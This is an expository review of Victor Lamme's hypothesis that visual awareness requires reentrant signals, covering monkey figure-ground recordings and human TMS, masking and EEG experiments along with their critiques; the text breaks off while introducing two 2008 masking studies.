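# Victor Lamme's human experiments on reentrant processing and visual awareness

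## The idea under test and the methods used

Victor Lamme is a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam who studies visual awareness, the conscious experience of seeing something. When an image reaches the eyes, signals first pass from lower visual areas of the brain to higher ones, which is called feedforward processing. The higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, which is called reentrant processing. Lamme proposed that people see something consciously only when these return signals arrive.

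The idea came largely from recordings in monkeys. Between 2005 and 2012, Lamme's group tested it in human volunteers, mainly in four experiments. Heinen, Jolij and Lamme (2005) and Jolij and Lamme (2005) disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) hid figures by showing another image immediately afterward, and Fahrenfort and colleagues (2012) compared visible faces with invisible ones.

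### One image, followed through the brain

Suppose a screen shows a square made of short lines tilted to the left, on a background of otherwise identical lines tilted to the right. Brightness and colour are the same everywhere, so only the tilt distinguishes the square from its surroundings.

Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the middle of the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. *Zap! Magnetic tricks on conscious and unconscious vision* (Lamme, 2006) puts their earliest arrival there at 30 or 40 milliseconds (ms) after the image appears. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking and transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reviews recordings from people and gives 55 to 70 ms, noting that these times vary with the species and the stimulus. Each V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the scene,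 its receptive field, which is typically about one degree across, or the width of a little finger at arm's length. The neuron responds best to lines of a particular tilt within that patch.

From V1 the signals go on to V2 and V3 and then to the rest of the extrastriate cortex, the visual areas beyond V1. Along the way, receptive fields grow larger and neurons become selective for more complex things, such as curves, shapes and eventually whole objects. By 100 ms the signals are well on their way into the temporal and parietal lobes. So the first pass alone sorts the image a good deal. Feedforward input is enough, for example, for a neuron to respond to faces and not to houses.

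Once a higher area is active, it can send signals back, and feedforward and reentrant signals then overlap. Some researchers treat human brain activity before 100 ms as feedforward and later activity as reentrant. This boundary is rough because, as Tapia and Beck point out, exchanges between neighbouring areas and signalling through sideways connections within one area can begin earlier. Many papers call reentrant processing "recurrent" or "feedback" processing, and "recurrent" often includes signalling through the sideways connections too.

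### The figure-ground signal in monkeys

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 while monkeys viewed displays like the tilted-line square, or similar displays made of moving dots. Even when the texture inside a neuron's receptive field was the same in both cases, almost every neuron responded more strongly when that patch belonged to the figure than when it belonged to the background. The two responses were identical for roughly the first 100 ms and separated only afterwards.

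A V1 neuron could not produce this difference by itself. Someone looking at the screen through a hole one degree wide would see left-tilted lines but couldn't tell whether they formed a small square or covered the whole screen. Telling the two apart requires information about lines several degrees away, which must reach the neuron from other neurons. Those could be neighbours in V1, or neurons in higher areas with receptive fields large enough to cover much of the figure.

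Simple edge detection would not explain the result either, because a mechanism that only registered a nearby change of tilt should have strengthened the response on both sides of the figure's border. Lamme found the stronger response only when the receptive field lay inside the figure; it was absent just outside, even close to the border. Zipser, Lamme and Schiller (1996), in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex*, then obtained the effect with figures that differed from the background in depth, colour or luminance as well as tilt, and found that it extended over about 8 to 10 degrees.

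To separate a figure from its background, the visual system seems to first find the borders and then treat the area inside them as a separate surface. According to the review *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* (2023), recordings show that V1 neurons become selective for line tilt at about 40 ms, for the boundary of the square about 40 ms later, and for the square as a whole after about another 40 ms. When Lamme and his colleagues removed a large part of the extrastriate cortex, including V4 and the motion area MT, V1 neurons kept their selectivity for tilt and for the boundary but lost their extra response to the interior. This is the most direct evidence in monkeys that the second step, surface segregation, needs signals from higher areas.

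Three further studies tied the late signal to perception:

- Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, found that anaesthesia abolished the figure-ground difference and left the neurons' ordinary tuning intact.
- Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, trained monkeys to look towards a figure when there was one and to keep their eyes still when there was none. The animals occasionally kept still although a figure was present. On those trials V1 activity after 100 ms lacked the figure-ground difference.
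- Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002), in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, used backward masking, in which a second image follows so quickly that the first becomes hard or impossible to see.

The 2002 study is closest to the later human work. Monkeys had to move their eyes to a textured square, and a mask of randomly placed textured squares followed it at various intervals. When the mask came within about 50 ms, the monkeys located the square no better than chance and the figure-ground signal was absent, but the initial V1 response, with its selectivity for tilt, was unaffected. At longer intervals, accuracy and the figure-ground signal rose together. Slovin and colleagues, in *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility*, later measured V1 with a voltage-sensitive dye and also found a weaker figure-ground signal at short intervals, when the monkeys performed worse.

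Lamme and his coauthors concluded that the mask interrupts the exchange between V1 and higher areas. They did not record the return signals but inferred them from the lateness of the figure-ground signal and from earlier evidence that this signal depends on extrastriate cortex. Other researchers have disputed that inference. Supèr and colleagues (2010), in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, noted that some influences from outside the receptive field arrive too early to come from higher areas, and that inactivating V2, the main source of feedback to V1, leaves certain of these influences unchanged. The early influences may, however, be a different phenomenon from the late response to a figure's interior. Supèr and Romeo (2012), in *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, modelled masking as inhibition between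 neurons, without any interrupted feedback. Their model shows that masking could work this way, but it does not explain the results obtained after extrastriate cortex was removed. The late signal therefore seems to depend at least partly on higher areas, but the mask's effect on it has more than one possible explanation.

A separate concern is that attention could have raised the response to the figure in most of the early experiments, because the monkey had a reason to attend to it. The figure was also smaller than the background, which could have had the same effect. Van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues (2026), in *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, made figure and background regions equally wide and gave monkeys a task in which the distinction was irrelevant. V1 still responded more to figures, but the effect was small, and only 26% of recording sites showed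 a significant difference even when all the cues to the figure were combined. Attention therefore does not seem to explain the entire original effect, but it probably made it larger.

Supèr and colleagues also report an awkward result from the study of monkeys with damaged extrastriate cortex. The loss of feedback impaired the perception of figure and ground, yet the animals could still detect textured figures. Either they saw the figures without the late signal, which would count against Lamme's idea, or they responded to figures that they did not consciously see. Researchers cannot tell which from eye movements, but they can at least ask human subjects what they saw.

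### A prediction that could fail

Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) drew the distinction in general terms in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, writing that the feedforward sweep is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness". In Lamme's 2006 version, the sweep can drive actions, but an organized conscious percept arises only after higher areas send signals back.

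The hypothesis predicts that people should be unaware of an image if it sets off feedforward processing up to the higher areas but experimenters prevent the reentrant processing that would normally follow. People may still respond to the image correctly. If they clearly saw images under those conditions, the hypothesis would be false.

Every theory of vision predicts that stopping signals from getting past V1 will abolish awareness. To show that awareness depends on reentrant processing, an experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that feedforward processing survived, such as a normal early brain response or correct guesses about the unseen image.

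Finding reentrant processing without awareness would be less damaging. It would show that reentrant processing is not enough to produce awareness, but awareness might still require it. Tapia and Beck defend only the claim that it does. They cite experiments in which the brain combined features over hundreds of milliseconds, presumably through recurrent processing, although participants were never aware of the images.

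Lamme also applied the idea to blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but guess correctly about what is there. They can guess because some signals bypass V1 and reach extrastriate areas. On Lamme's account, they have no visual experience because the signals returning from those areas have no intact V1 to reach.

### Masks, electrodes and magnetic pulses

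Whether a mask leaves the first pass intact depends on the kind of mask. If it covers the same place as the target and follows almost at once, the two images can blend in the eye and the early visual system, which degrades the feedforward signal. Blending is strongest when there is no delay. Masks that sit beside the target without overlapping it have little effect at zero delay and the most effect at around 50 ms, which suggests that they interfere with something later than the first pass. Researchers who use overlapping images have to rule out blending before they can attribute a result to lost reentrant processing.

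EEG can show whether the early response survived. Electrodes on the scalp record the summed electrical activity of large groups of neurons, millisecond by millisecond. The skull blurs the signal, so its location is much less certain than its timing. Researchers can compare recordings for seen and unseen images and find when they diverge. Activity that appears only when people see a figure is a correlate of the experience. It might produce the experience, follow from it, or reflect the extra attention that a visible figure attracts. EEG also does not directly record which way signals travel. Late activity over the back of the head, after activity further forward, fits reentrant processing, but the direction is inferred.

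Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can test whether brain activity plays a causal role in seeing. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs the cortex beneath it. If a pulse to the back of the head at a certain moment makes an image invisible, and a pulse elsewhere or at another moment does not, activity in that region around that moment was needed to see the image. The location is only approximate, because pulses aimed at V1 can also affect V2 and V3.

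Pulses to this region suppress vision most reliably about 100 ms after the image appears. Lamme argued that the feedforward signal has passed through V1 by then, so the pulse must be disrupting the return signals. But the first signals reach V1 in humans at about 60 ms, only 40 ms before a pulse at 100 ms. Tapia and Beck add that the effective window in different studies runs from 60 to 140 ms, and its early end coincides with the arrival of the feedforward signal.

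Tapia and Beck also describe a way to check whether TMS disrupts only reentrant processing. An image made invisible by a visual mask can still speed up the response to a similar image that follows. Many researchers attribute this effect, called priming, to feedforward processing. If TMS removed only reentrant processing, priming should still occur, as it does with a mask. In the few experiments they found, with pulses delivered between 60 and 100 ms, priming was weaker or absent. They warn that these studies differed too much in method for a firm conclusion. Still, a TMS pulse that abolishes awareness may have disrupted feedforward processing too, and its timing alone cannot rule this out.

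Lamme proposed two tests. One was to record EEG or functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to see whether signals still reach the extrastriate areas after the pulse. The other was to deliver the pulse earlier, at 30–50 ms, when it should block the feedforward signal and eliminate both awareness and correct guessing.

### Detecting, identifying and reporting

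"Seeing" the tilted-line square could mean several things in an experiment. A person detects it if they can tell that it was there or which side of the screen it appeared on. They identify it if they can tell what it was, for instance a square and not a circle. They may also report being aware of it, by answering yes to "did you see it?" or by rating how clear it looked.

These measures can give different results. Tapia and Beck describe an experiment in which both masks and TMS made targets seem less visible, but people remained just as good at choosing where the target had been. In another, which Lamme discusses at length, Boyer, Harrison and Ro gave TMS pulses about 100 ms after showing a small tilted bar or a faint patch of colour. On most trials with a pulse, people said they had not seen the tilt or the colour, but they did far better than chance when asked to guess it.

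On many trials, however, they noticed that something had appeared, and their guesses were more accurate when they felt more confident. Lamme calls this type II blindsight. In type I, which some patients with V1 damage have, there is usually no awareness at all, and confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Such results raise the problem of the response criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying "I saw it". Two people may be equally good at telling a square from an empty background, but if one says yes to the faintest impression and the other only when certain, the cautious one will report fewer squares and appear less aware. Someone who denies seeing a square but then guesses its position correctly may have processed it unconsciously, or may have seen it dimly and thought the impression too weak to count. A forced choice between two positions largely avoids the criterion,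 since the person must pick one, but it measures how well they can tell the positions apart, not whether they experienced anything.

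## The two magnetic stimulation experiments of 2005

### Two periods in early visual cortex

In *Figure-ground segregation requires two distinct periods of activity in V1* (2005), Heinen, Jolij and Lamme measured how well people could tell two images apart by separating a figure from its background. They used magnetic pulses to disturb early visual cortex (V1 and neighbouring areas such as V2 or V3). People needed this region during two separate periods, at about 130–160 ms and 250–280 ms. The second period in particular is too late for the first pass alone to explain easily.

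Two periods would fit border detection followed by surface segregation, but a drop in correct answers doesn't show which step failed. A follow-up from Lamme's group, *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* (Wokke, Sligte and colleagues, 2012), used stimuli that could separate failures of the two steps.

Participants looked at a screen of random black and white dots. For 33 ms some or all of the dots shifted slightly, and then they stopped. There were three versions:

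- In the homogenous stimulus, all the dots moved in the same direction and no figure appeared.
- In the frame stimulus, a square ring of dots moved one way while the dots inside and outside it moved another way. People saw a frame hovering over the background.
- In the stack stimulus, the ring, the square inside it and the background each moved in a different direction. This looked like a small square lying on a larger one.

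All three versions contained the same amount of motion and flicker, and the frame and the stack had borders in the same places. Finding borders is enough to tell either figure from the homogeneous stimulus, but to tell a stack from a frame, the visual system also has to treat the inner square as a separate surface.

On most trials, two pulses, 23 ms apart, followed the stimulus. Wokke and colleagues chose the timing from a pilot that tested four people at 14 delays. They picked two windows in which pulses had impaired performance (96–119 ms and 236–259 ms) and one in between in which pulses had not (156–179 ms). Thirteen people took part in the main experiment. Two of them did the task too poorly to provide a useful baseline, which left 11 for the analysis, with about 200 trials each per condition.

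Pulses at 96–119 ms made people worse at recognizing both frames and stacks. Pulses at 236–259 ms made them worse only at stacks, which they more often mistook for frames. This error would be expected if people still found the borders but no longer separated the inner surface from the background. Pulses at 156–179 ms impaired neither figure. In a control session with seven of the participants, the experimenters turned the coil away from the head, so that it clicked without stimulating the brain. Responses became slower, but accuracy did not change.

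The early effect is harder to interpret. Pulses at 96–119 ms made people confuse frames with stacks, in both directions, but did not make them mistake more figures for the homogenous stimulus, as they should have if the pulses had simply stopped them from finding borders. In the EEG, brain responses to stacks and frames differed between 227 and 313 ms without pulses, and the early pulses abolished that difference. Both results suggest that the early disturbance spoiled information that surface segregation needed more than 100 ms later. Wokke and colleagues also scored the percentage of correct answers, which cannot fully separate a loss of sensitivity from a greater readiness to press the button for "frame".

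The results of the two studies match fairly well for the late period, since 236–259 ms overlaps with 250–280 ms, but less well for the early one. The effective window in the 2012 study ended at 119 ms, before the first period in the 2005 study began, and the ineffective window started at 156 ms, just inside that period. Differences in stimuli or equipment might explain the shift, but the exact times shouldn't carry much weight.

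Both experiments support the idea that early visual cortex still contributes to vision long after the first signals have passed through it, which recordings alone could not establish. But participants in the 2012 task chose between three stimuli and did not report how clearly they saw them, and a person who mistakes a stack for a frame is still seeing something.

### Feedback or sideways connections

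Late activity in V1 and V2 could also come from the sideways connections within those areas. These conduct signals about ten times more slowly than the connections between areas, so one might expect their effects to be late.

Wokke and colleagues base their case for feedback on the gap between the two effective windows. When pulses came at 156–179 ms, people could still tell stacks from frames, and the EEG difference between the two remained. If information had been spreading slowly through V1 and V2 the whole time, these pulses should have interrupted it. One explanation is that the important processing was in higher areas at that moment and returned to V1 and V2 later. The pulses were strong enough to affect perception, because they made people more likely to see a figure in the homogenous stimulus. Still, the argument relies on a null result in 11 people, and Wokke and colleagues acknowledge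 that a firm conclusion would require stimulating higher areas as well.

In *Confuse your illusion* (2013), Lamme's group had people judge an illusory figure, whose contours the visual system fills in, while magnetic pulses disrupted either early visual cortex (V1/V2) or the lateral occipital area, a higher area involved in recognizing shapes. The group found that both regions were necessary and concluded that feedback to early visual cortex contributes to the filling-in.

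An experiment on motion by Koivisto and colleagues, described in Railo and Hurme's (2021) review *Is the primary visual cortex necessary for blindsight-like behavior?*, gives a clearer sequence. Pulses to early visual cortex impaired the perception of motion direction when they came 20 or 60 ms after the motion ended. Pulses to the higher motion area MT did so at 40 ms. Feedback would produce this order of early, higher, early, but sideways connections within V1 don't predict it. The later pulse to early visual cortex also made people worse at guessing the direction when they said they had not seen it. This complicates Lamme's account, on which the first pass should have been enough for those guesses.

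Animal experiments allow more precise interventions. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used light to silence V1 during the delayed part of its response and concluded that recurrent processing is essential for perceiving figures. Silencing V1 late shows that the late activity matters, but doesn't by itself establish where that activity comes from. The best evidence for its source is still that monkeys lose the surface signal after higher areas are removed. Together, these results make feedback the more likely source of at least part of the late activity in people, though sideways connections probably contribute too. Attention is another possibility, since it can also act on V1 through feedback and a stack may attract more attention than a frame.

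### Guessing the expression of a face

The second experiment of 2005 addressed awareness more directly. In *Repression of unconscious information by conscious processing*, Jolij and Lamme (2005) tested whether a magnetic pulse could produce something like blindsight in people with healthy brains.

Ten people briefly saw four schematic faces, three neutral and one either happy or sad. They first chose the odd face's expression as quickly as they could, and then its location. They received feedback only on the expression. A large round coil, placed 1.5 cm above the bony bump at the back of the skull, delivered a magnetic pulse 110 or 130 ms after the faces appeared.

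With the pulse at 110 ms, people could not report where the odd face had been, yet they chose its expression correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Pulses at 130 ms had no similar effect. Jolij and Lamme called the result affective blindsight, after patients with V1 damage who can guess the emotion on a face they report not seeing. Under Lamme's hypothesis, a natural explanation is that the first pass carried some information about the expression to other parts of the brain before the pulse disrupted the reentrant processing needed to see the face.

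This explanation assumes that the participants did not see the face, but the evidence for that is indirect. According to Railo and Hurme, the experiment included no subjective reports of visibility. It showed that participants did not know the face's location, but someone could have a faint conscious impression that the display looked cheerful without knowing which face was responsible. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because the location question always came second, when a weak impression had had longer to fade. Participants also received no feedback to help them improve at locating the face.

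The paper takes its title from its more surprising finding, that participants lost their ability to report the expression when they had practised the task for longer or when the faces were easier to see. Jolij and Lamme proposed that conscious information suppresses access to unconscious information, because if unconscious information simply added to what people saw consciously, better visibility should not have made their answers worse. They suggested that practice and better visibility made people more confident, and that with more confidence they stopped drawing on what they had registered unconsciously.

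The link through confidence was an assumption, and the results would look the same if people had merely changed strategy. Someone who sees almost nothing may go with a vague feeling, while someone who glimpses part of a face may try to work out the answer from the glimpse and do worse. People would then be using different evidence, without any active repression. The effect may also be due to chance. It appeared in ten people at one pulse time and not at another, and only at certain stages of training and levels of visibility, so it needs a replication before it can support a theory about what consciousness does.

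Some evidence also points the other way. In *Unconscious processing of orientation and color without primary visual cortex*, Boyer, Harrison and Ro (2005) found that accuracy rose with confidence. Railo and Hurme note that guesses about supposedly unseen features were 100% correct at the highest confidence level. If confidence shut out unconscious information, one might have expected the opposite. The comparison isn't exact, because Boyer and colleagues measured confidence in single answers, while Jolij and Lamme meant confidence in the task as a whole. A better test would keep the faces equally visible, raise or lower people's confidence with misleading feedback, and see whether their judgements of expression changed.

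### Unseen, or seen too faintly to report

Most later studies of TMS-induced blindsight did ask people whether they had seen the stimulus, which raised the problem of the response criterion. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris tested whether the criterion could fully explain the effect in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (2013).

In their first experiment, ten people, including the three authors, looked for a faint bar tilted to the left or right. On a third of trials there was no bar. A magnetic pulse followed after 100 ms, either to the back of the head or, as a control, to the top of the head, away from the visual cortex. Participants said whether they had seen anything and then had to choose left or right, even if guessing.

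When people answered "no" after a pulse to the visual cortex, they still chose the correct tilt more often than chance, which meets the usual standard for blindsight. The same happened when the pulse went to the top of the head, where it should not have affected vision, so the pattern didn't depend on disrupting V1. Lloyd and colleagues point out that earlier studies lacked the control conditions needed to notice this.

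They then calculated sensitivity, written d′, which takes account of false alarms as well as hits:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a person says "yes" when the bar is there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "yes" when it is not. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose one person has 60% hits and 5% false alarms, and another has 85% hits and 20% false alarms. The first denies seeing 40% of the bars and the second only 15%, but d′ is about 1.9 for both, which means they see equally well and the first is more cautious about saying "yes".

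If people had truly unconscious information about the bar, their sensitivity should have been higher in the forced choice than in the yes-or-no task. Lloyd and colleagues found no such difference in any of their three experiments. They suggest that the pulses may make people cautious. Stimulating the visual cortex can produce phosphenes, which are brief illusory flashes, and people who want to avoid mistaking a flash for the bar may say "yes" only when they are sure.

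This criticism applies fully to Boyer and colleagues, whose procedure the first experiment followed, but only partly to Jolij and Lamme. Jolij and Lamme's participants made two forced choices, and as Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge, d′ was higher for expression than for location. Caution about answering "yes" cannot explain that difference. The weakness in Jolij and Lamme's experiment is that failing to locate a face is poor evidence that the participant did not see it.

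Railo and Hurme reviewed 23 studies and found little evidence that healthy people under TMS can use strictly unconscious information about tilt, colour or motion. They judged it too early to draw firm conclusions about emotion. A later study by Filmer and Monsell found that pulses disturbed the perception of neutral body postures more than that of emotional ones. This fits the idea that emotional information is harder to suppress, but the bodies remained partly visible.

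They also argue that the timing of Jolij and Lamme's effect counts against an unconscious route that bypasses V1 completely, since such a route should work whenever the pulse comes. This is a good objection to one explanation of blindsight, but a weaker one to Lamme's, in which information can pass through V1 before the pulse arrives.

The result in the review most favourable to Lamme comes from Hurme and colleagues (2017), who studied something simpler than expressions. They used the fact that people respond faster to two stimuli than to one. They gave pulses that hid the second stimulus, and looked only at trials on which people were confident that they had seen just one. A pulse at 60 ms stopped the hidden stimulus from speeding up the response, but a pulse at 90 ms did not. This is close to what Lamme had predicted for earlier and later pulses. In later experiments with colour and motion,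 however, the hidden stimulus lost its influence at every pulse time tested. The difference between earlier and later pulses may hold only for the presence or rough location of a stimulus.

### A larger, preregistered test

In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) tested the timing prediction on a much larger scale and registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Fifty people completed the experiment, each doing 1,920 trials.

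On half the trials, a faint arrow appeared for 20 ms in flickering visual noise. The other trials showed either a different shape or only noise. Participants said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything, and whether the arrow pointed left or right. Every trial with real stimulation included a pulse at 110 ms, chosen because earlier studies had used pulses at about that time to induce blindsight. Most of these trials also included a second pulse, either early (30 or 70 ms) or late (150 or 190 ms). Allen and colleagues compared each condition with sham stimulation.

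They measured conscious detection as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They measured unconscious discrimination by how often people got the arrow's direction right on trials where they denied seeing the arrow or anything else.

Only the pulse at 110 ms lowered conscious detection, by 0.08. People who denied seeing anything still chose the right direction 65% of the time, about 9 percentage points less often than with sham stimulation. Because the pulse impaired both conscious detection and the ability to choose the right direction without reported awareness, Allen and colleagues did not regard the result as a clean case of blindsight.

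Adding an early pulse reduced unconscious discrimination more than adding a late one. The evidence for this difference was weak when the researchers pooled the two early times and the two late times, and strong when they compared 30 ms with 190 ms. They had predicted this result from Lamme's account. But early pulses also reduced conscious detection more than late pulses did, by 0.06, and the evidence for that difference was very strong. The researchers had expected late pulses to reduce detection more if awareness depended specially on later processing.

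Late pulses instead made people readier to say they had seen the arrow, whether or not it was there. Allen and colleagues suggest that early processing may be mainly about perception and later processing about the decision to report. But the shift in criterion was small and came from an exploratory analysis they had not registered. Lloyd and colleagues had suspected a shift in the opposite direction, towards caution.

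Allen and colleagues themselves describe how a defender of Lamme could reply. Reentrant signals depend on the first pass, so an early pulse that degrades the first pass will also degrade everything that follows, and conscious detection should suffer even if awareness arises only later. Wokke and colleagues' early pulses had such an effect, eliminating a difference in brain activity more than 100 ms later. Allen and colleagues answer that it is difficult to maintain a distinction between activity that merely enables awareness and activity that constitutes it. They may be right, but their experiment cannot remove the distinction. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, a 2014 review, makes the same point about TMS in general, which can show that activity is crucial for a conscious percept, but not whether that activity is part of the experience or only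 a prerequisite.

The design also gave late pulses little chance to have an effect. Every active trial included a pulse at 110 ms, so reentrant processing may already have been disturbed before the late pulse arrived. The late pulses, at 150 and 190 ms, were also close to the window in which Wokke and colleagues found that pulses did not impair the recognition of figures. Wokke and colleagues' second effective window began at 236 ms, later than any pulse that Allen and colleagues gave. Seeing an arrow that differs from its background in brightness may not require that late stage. The experiment is a fair challenge to the idea that pulses after 100 ms selectively remove awareness, but it leaves the late period found in 2005 untested.

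## The 2007 masking experiment

When a magnetic pulse makes an image invisible, it is hard to know whether the first pass of signals survived. In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007), Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme instead hid a figure with a visual mask. They used EEG to look for the pattern Lamme's group had reported in monkeys in 2002, in which the early response survives the mask but the later figure-ground signal disappears.

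### One trial

For about 16 ms, the screen shows either a square of tilted lines on a background of lines with a different tilt, or a texture of lines that all tilt the same way. A pattern mask or a plain grey screen follows, and the participant says whether there was a square.

People were right 96.5% of the time after the grey screen and 51.4% of the time after the mask, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants, three of them because they detected masked squares more often than chance.

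Those exclusions make the masked squares seem slightly less visible than they were. Scores vary by chance, so some people who could detect a few masked squares will have scored near 50% and stayed in the sample. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, criticize a similar practice in experiments on attention, where selecting "blind" participants afterwards leads researchers to underestimate what people were aware of. The bias was probably small here, because only three people were removed for this reason.

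A person can also score near 50% and still have some sensitivity to the square. Suppose half the displays contain a square, and a very cautious person says "yes" to 5% of the displays with a square and 1% of those without. That person is right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from someone who saw nothing, yet d′ is about 0.7.

### Subtracting the lines and the mask

The lines and the mask produce much larger brain responses than the presence of a square does, so the researchers had to remove them. They did this by balancing the tilts of the lines. The textures used four tilts, and two of them, called A and B here, are enough to show the method:

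| Display | Lines in the middle | Lines around it |
|---|---|---|
| Square | A | B |
| Square | B | A |
| No square | A | A |
| No square | B | B |

The two displays with a square contain A once and B once in the middle of the screen, and so do the two displays without a square. The same is true of the surroundings. A V1 neuron that receives signals from one small patch therefore gets the same input, on average, from both kinds of display. Subtracting the average response to the displays without a square from the average response to those with one cancels the responses to individual lines.

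The mask cancels too, because the same masks follow both kinds of display. If L is the response to the lines, M the response to the mask and S the response to the square, then:

(L + S + M) − (L + M) = S

This assumes that the responses add up. If a square changes the brain's response to the mask that follows it, that change stays in the result. S also contains the response to the square's border, not just surface segregation, because a patch that straddles the border includes both tilts, which never happens in a plain display.

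### An early response without a visible square

The square produced a measurable difference at 78–109 ms whether or not people could see it. Further differences appeared at 109–141 ms and 180–305 ms, but only without a mask.

The early difference is the most valuable part of the result. It appeared over extrastriate cortex, so information about an invisible square had travelled beyond V1. It depended on the square itself and not just the lines, since the subtraction had removed the response to the lines. A mask that simply erased the image in the eye or in V1 would have abolished this early difference too.

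Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme relied heavily on a null result when they inferred the loss of reentrant processing from the missing later activity. With 16 participants, a weak response can easily be lost in the noise, so the mask may have reduced the later activity without abolishing it. They could also have missed a small reduction in the early response, which they claimed was intact.

### From "later and further back" to reentrant

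The activity at 109–141 ms lay further back on the scalp than the extrastriate activity before it. Because the first signals had already passed through the back of the visual cortex, the researchers concluded that this later activity reflected signals returning from higher areas.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but the order of the two responses does not establish it, because the slower sideways connections within V1 and V2 could also have produced a late response. When Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme found a similar pattern in a follow-up, *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing leading up to visual perception* (2008), they attributed the later activity at the back of the head to a probable mixture of feedforward and feedback signals, and allowed that the earlier activity might already include some feedback.

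Scalp recordings also show only roughly where activity occurs in the brain. Both studies used a calculation called the surface Laplacian, which compares each electrode with its neighbours and emphasizes activity in the cortex just beneath it. This improves the spatial resolution to about 2 or 3 cm, which is enough to show that one response is farther back in the brain than another, but not to assign it to V1 with confidence. Fahrenfort and colleagues add that several events in the brain can merge into one peak, and that a single event can look like several when the difference between two conditions changes sign.

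Timing alone also cannot show whether a response comes from the first pass or from reentrant processing. In 2008 the group attributed a response that peaked at 121 ms to the first pass, although a year earlier it had associated a window that includes 121 ms with reentrant processing. The two responses appeared at different places on the scalp and the stimuli differed, so the studies don't contradict each other.

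Monkey experiments strengthen the argument for feedback. After Lamme's group removed higher areas, V1 lost only its extra response to a figure's interior. A loss of feedback could also explain why, in humans, an early response survives masking and a later one does not. However, the evidence for the direction of the signals comes from this comparison with monkeys, not from the EEG.

### Other ways a mask could work

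Older explanations of masking rely on inhibition. In lateral inhibition, neurons that respond to the mask suppress nearby neurons that respond to the target. In interchannel inhibition, signals from the mask travel along a fast pathway, catch up with slower signals from the target, and suppress them.

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme argued against lateral inhibition as the explanation for masking because the masked square still activated extrastriate cortex, which early suppression should have prevented. They conceded that they had not ruled out interchannel inhibition, in which fast signals from the square could have produced the early response before the mask suppressed the slower signals needed for seeing it.

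However, one version of interchannel inhibition is compatible with their conclusion. Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, describe a revised theory by Breitmeyer and Öğmen in which the slow pathway consists of feedback from higher areas. In this version, the mask's initial feedforward signals suppress the target's feedback signals, so the mask would disrupt reentrant processing through inhibition.

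Macknik and Martinez-Conde reject both that theory and Lamme's, and defend lateral inhibition. Many visual neurons fire when a stimulus appears and again when it disappears, and the second burst is called the after-discharge. In monkey V1, masks that follow a target suppress its after-discharge. In a test of 25 people with targets and masks of various durations, masking was strongest when the mask ended about 100 ms after the target. The interval between target onset and mask onset predicted masking less well. Feedback triggered by the target's appearance should not depend on when the target disappears, so Macknik and Martinez-Conde concluded that the late activity in V1 was an after-discharge.

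This objection is serious when researchers compare responses to a target alone. It applies less well to the textured square, because the lines disappear at the same moment whether or not they form a square, so ordinary after-discharges should cancel in the subtraction. An after-discharge could explain the result only if it were stronger for a figure than for a background, which would require the neurons to receive some signal about which lines belonged to the figure.

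Macknik and Martinez-Conde also question the monkey evidence. They say that removing so much cortex may disrupt the blood supply and other functions, and they cite a suggestion that eye movements moved the neurons' receptive fields across the figure's border. General damage is a real concern, but it does not readily explain such a selective loss.

*Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* presents Supèr and Romeo's inhibition model, which has two layers of neurons. Each second-layer neuron receives inhibition from every first-layer neuron that prefers the same feature. A large background therefore suppresses the response to itself, while a small figure stands out. A random pattern mask cut the response to the figure from 240 to 117 spikes per second and raised the response to the background, almost eliminating the difference between them. A uniform mask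 left the figure distinct, as it had in monkeys.

However, the model does not reproduce the sequence found in people. Its figure-ground difference arises in the first burst of activity, and the mask removes it at that stage. In the 2007 experiment, the mask left the first difference intact and removed the later ones. A model with several stages of inhibition might match the human results better.

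Masks can also weaken responses in higher areas directly. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* describes recordings by Kondo and Komatsu in which a mask reduced the response of monkey V4 neurons to a target. If something similar happened in the 2007 experiment, the returning signals may have been missing because the higher areas had less to send back. The mask would still have disrupted reentrant processing, but not selectively.

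### Two studies from 2008

In the 2007 experiment, only the invisible squares had a mask. Two studies in 2008 used masks on every trial and looked at differences in how well the masks worked.

Fahrenfort and colleagues showed 19 students a textured target for 100 ms and then a mask for about 17, 33 or 50 ms. The mask contained a square ring and hid the target much better for some people than for others. The researchers performed the same subtraction for each person and asked whether people with a larger brain response to the square were also better at detecting it.

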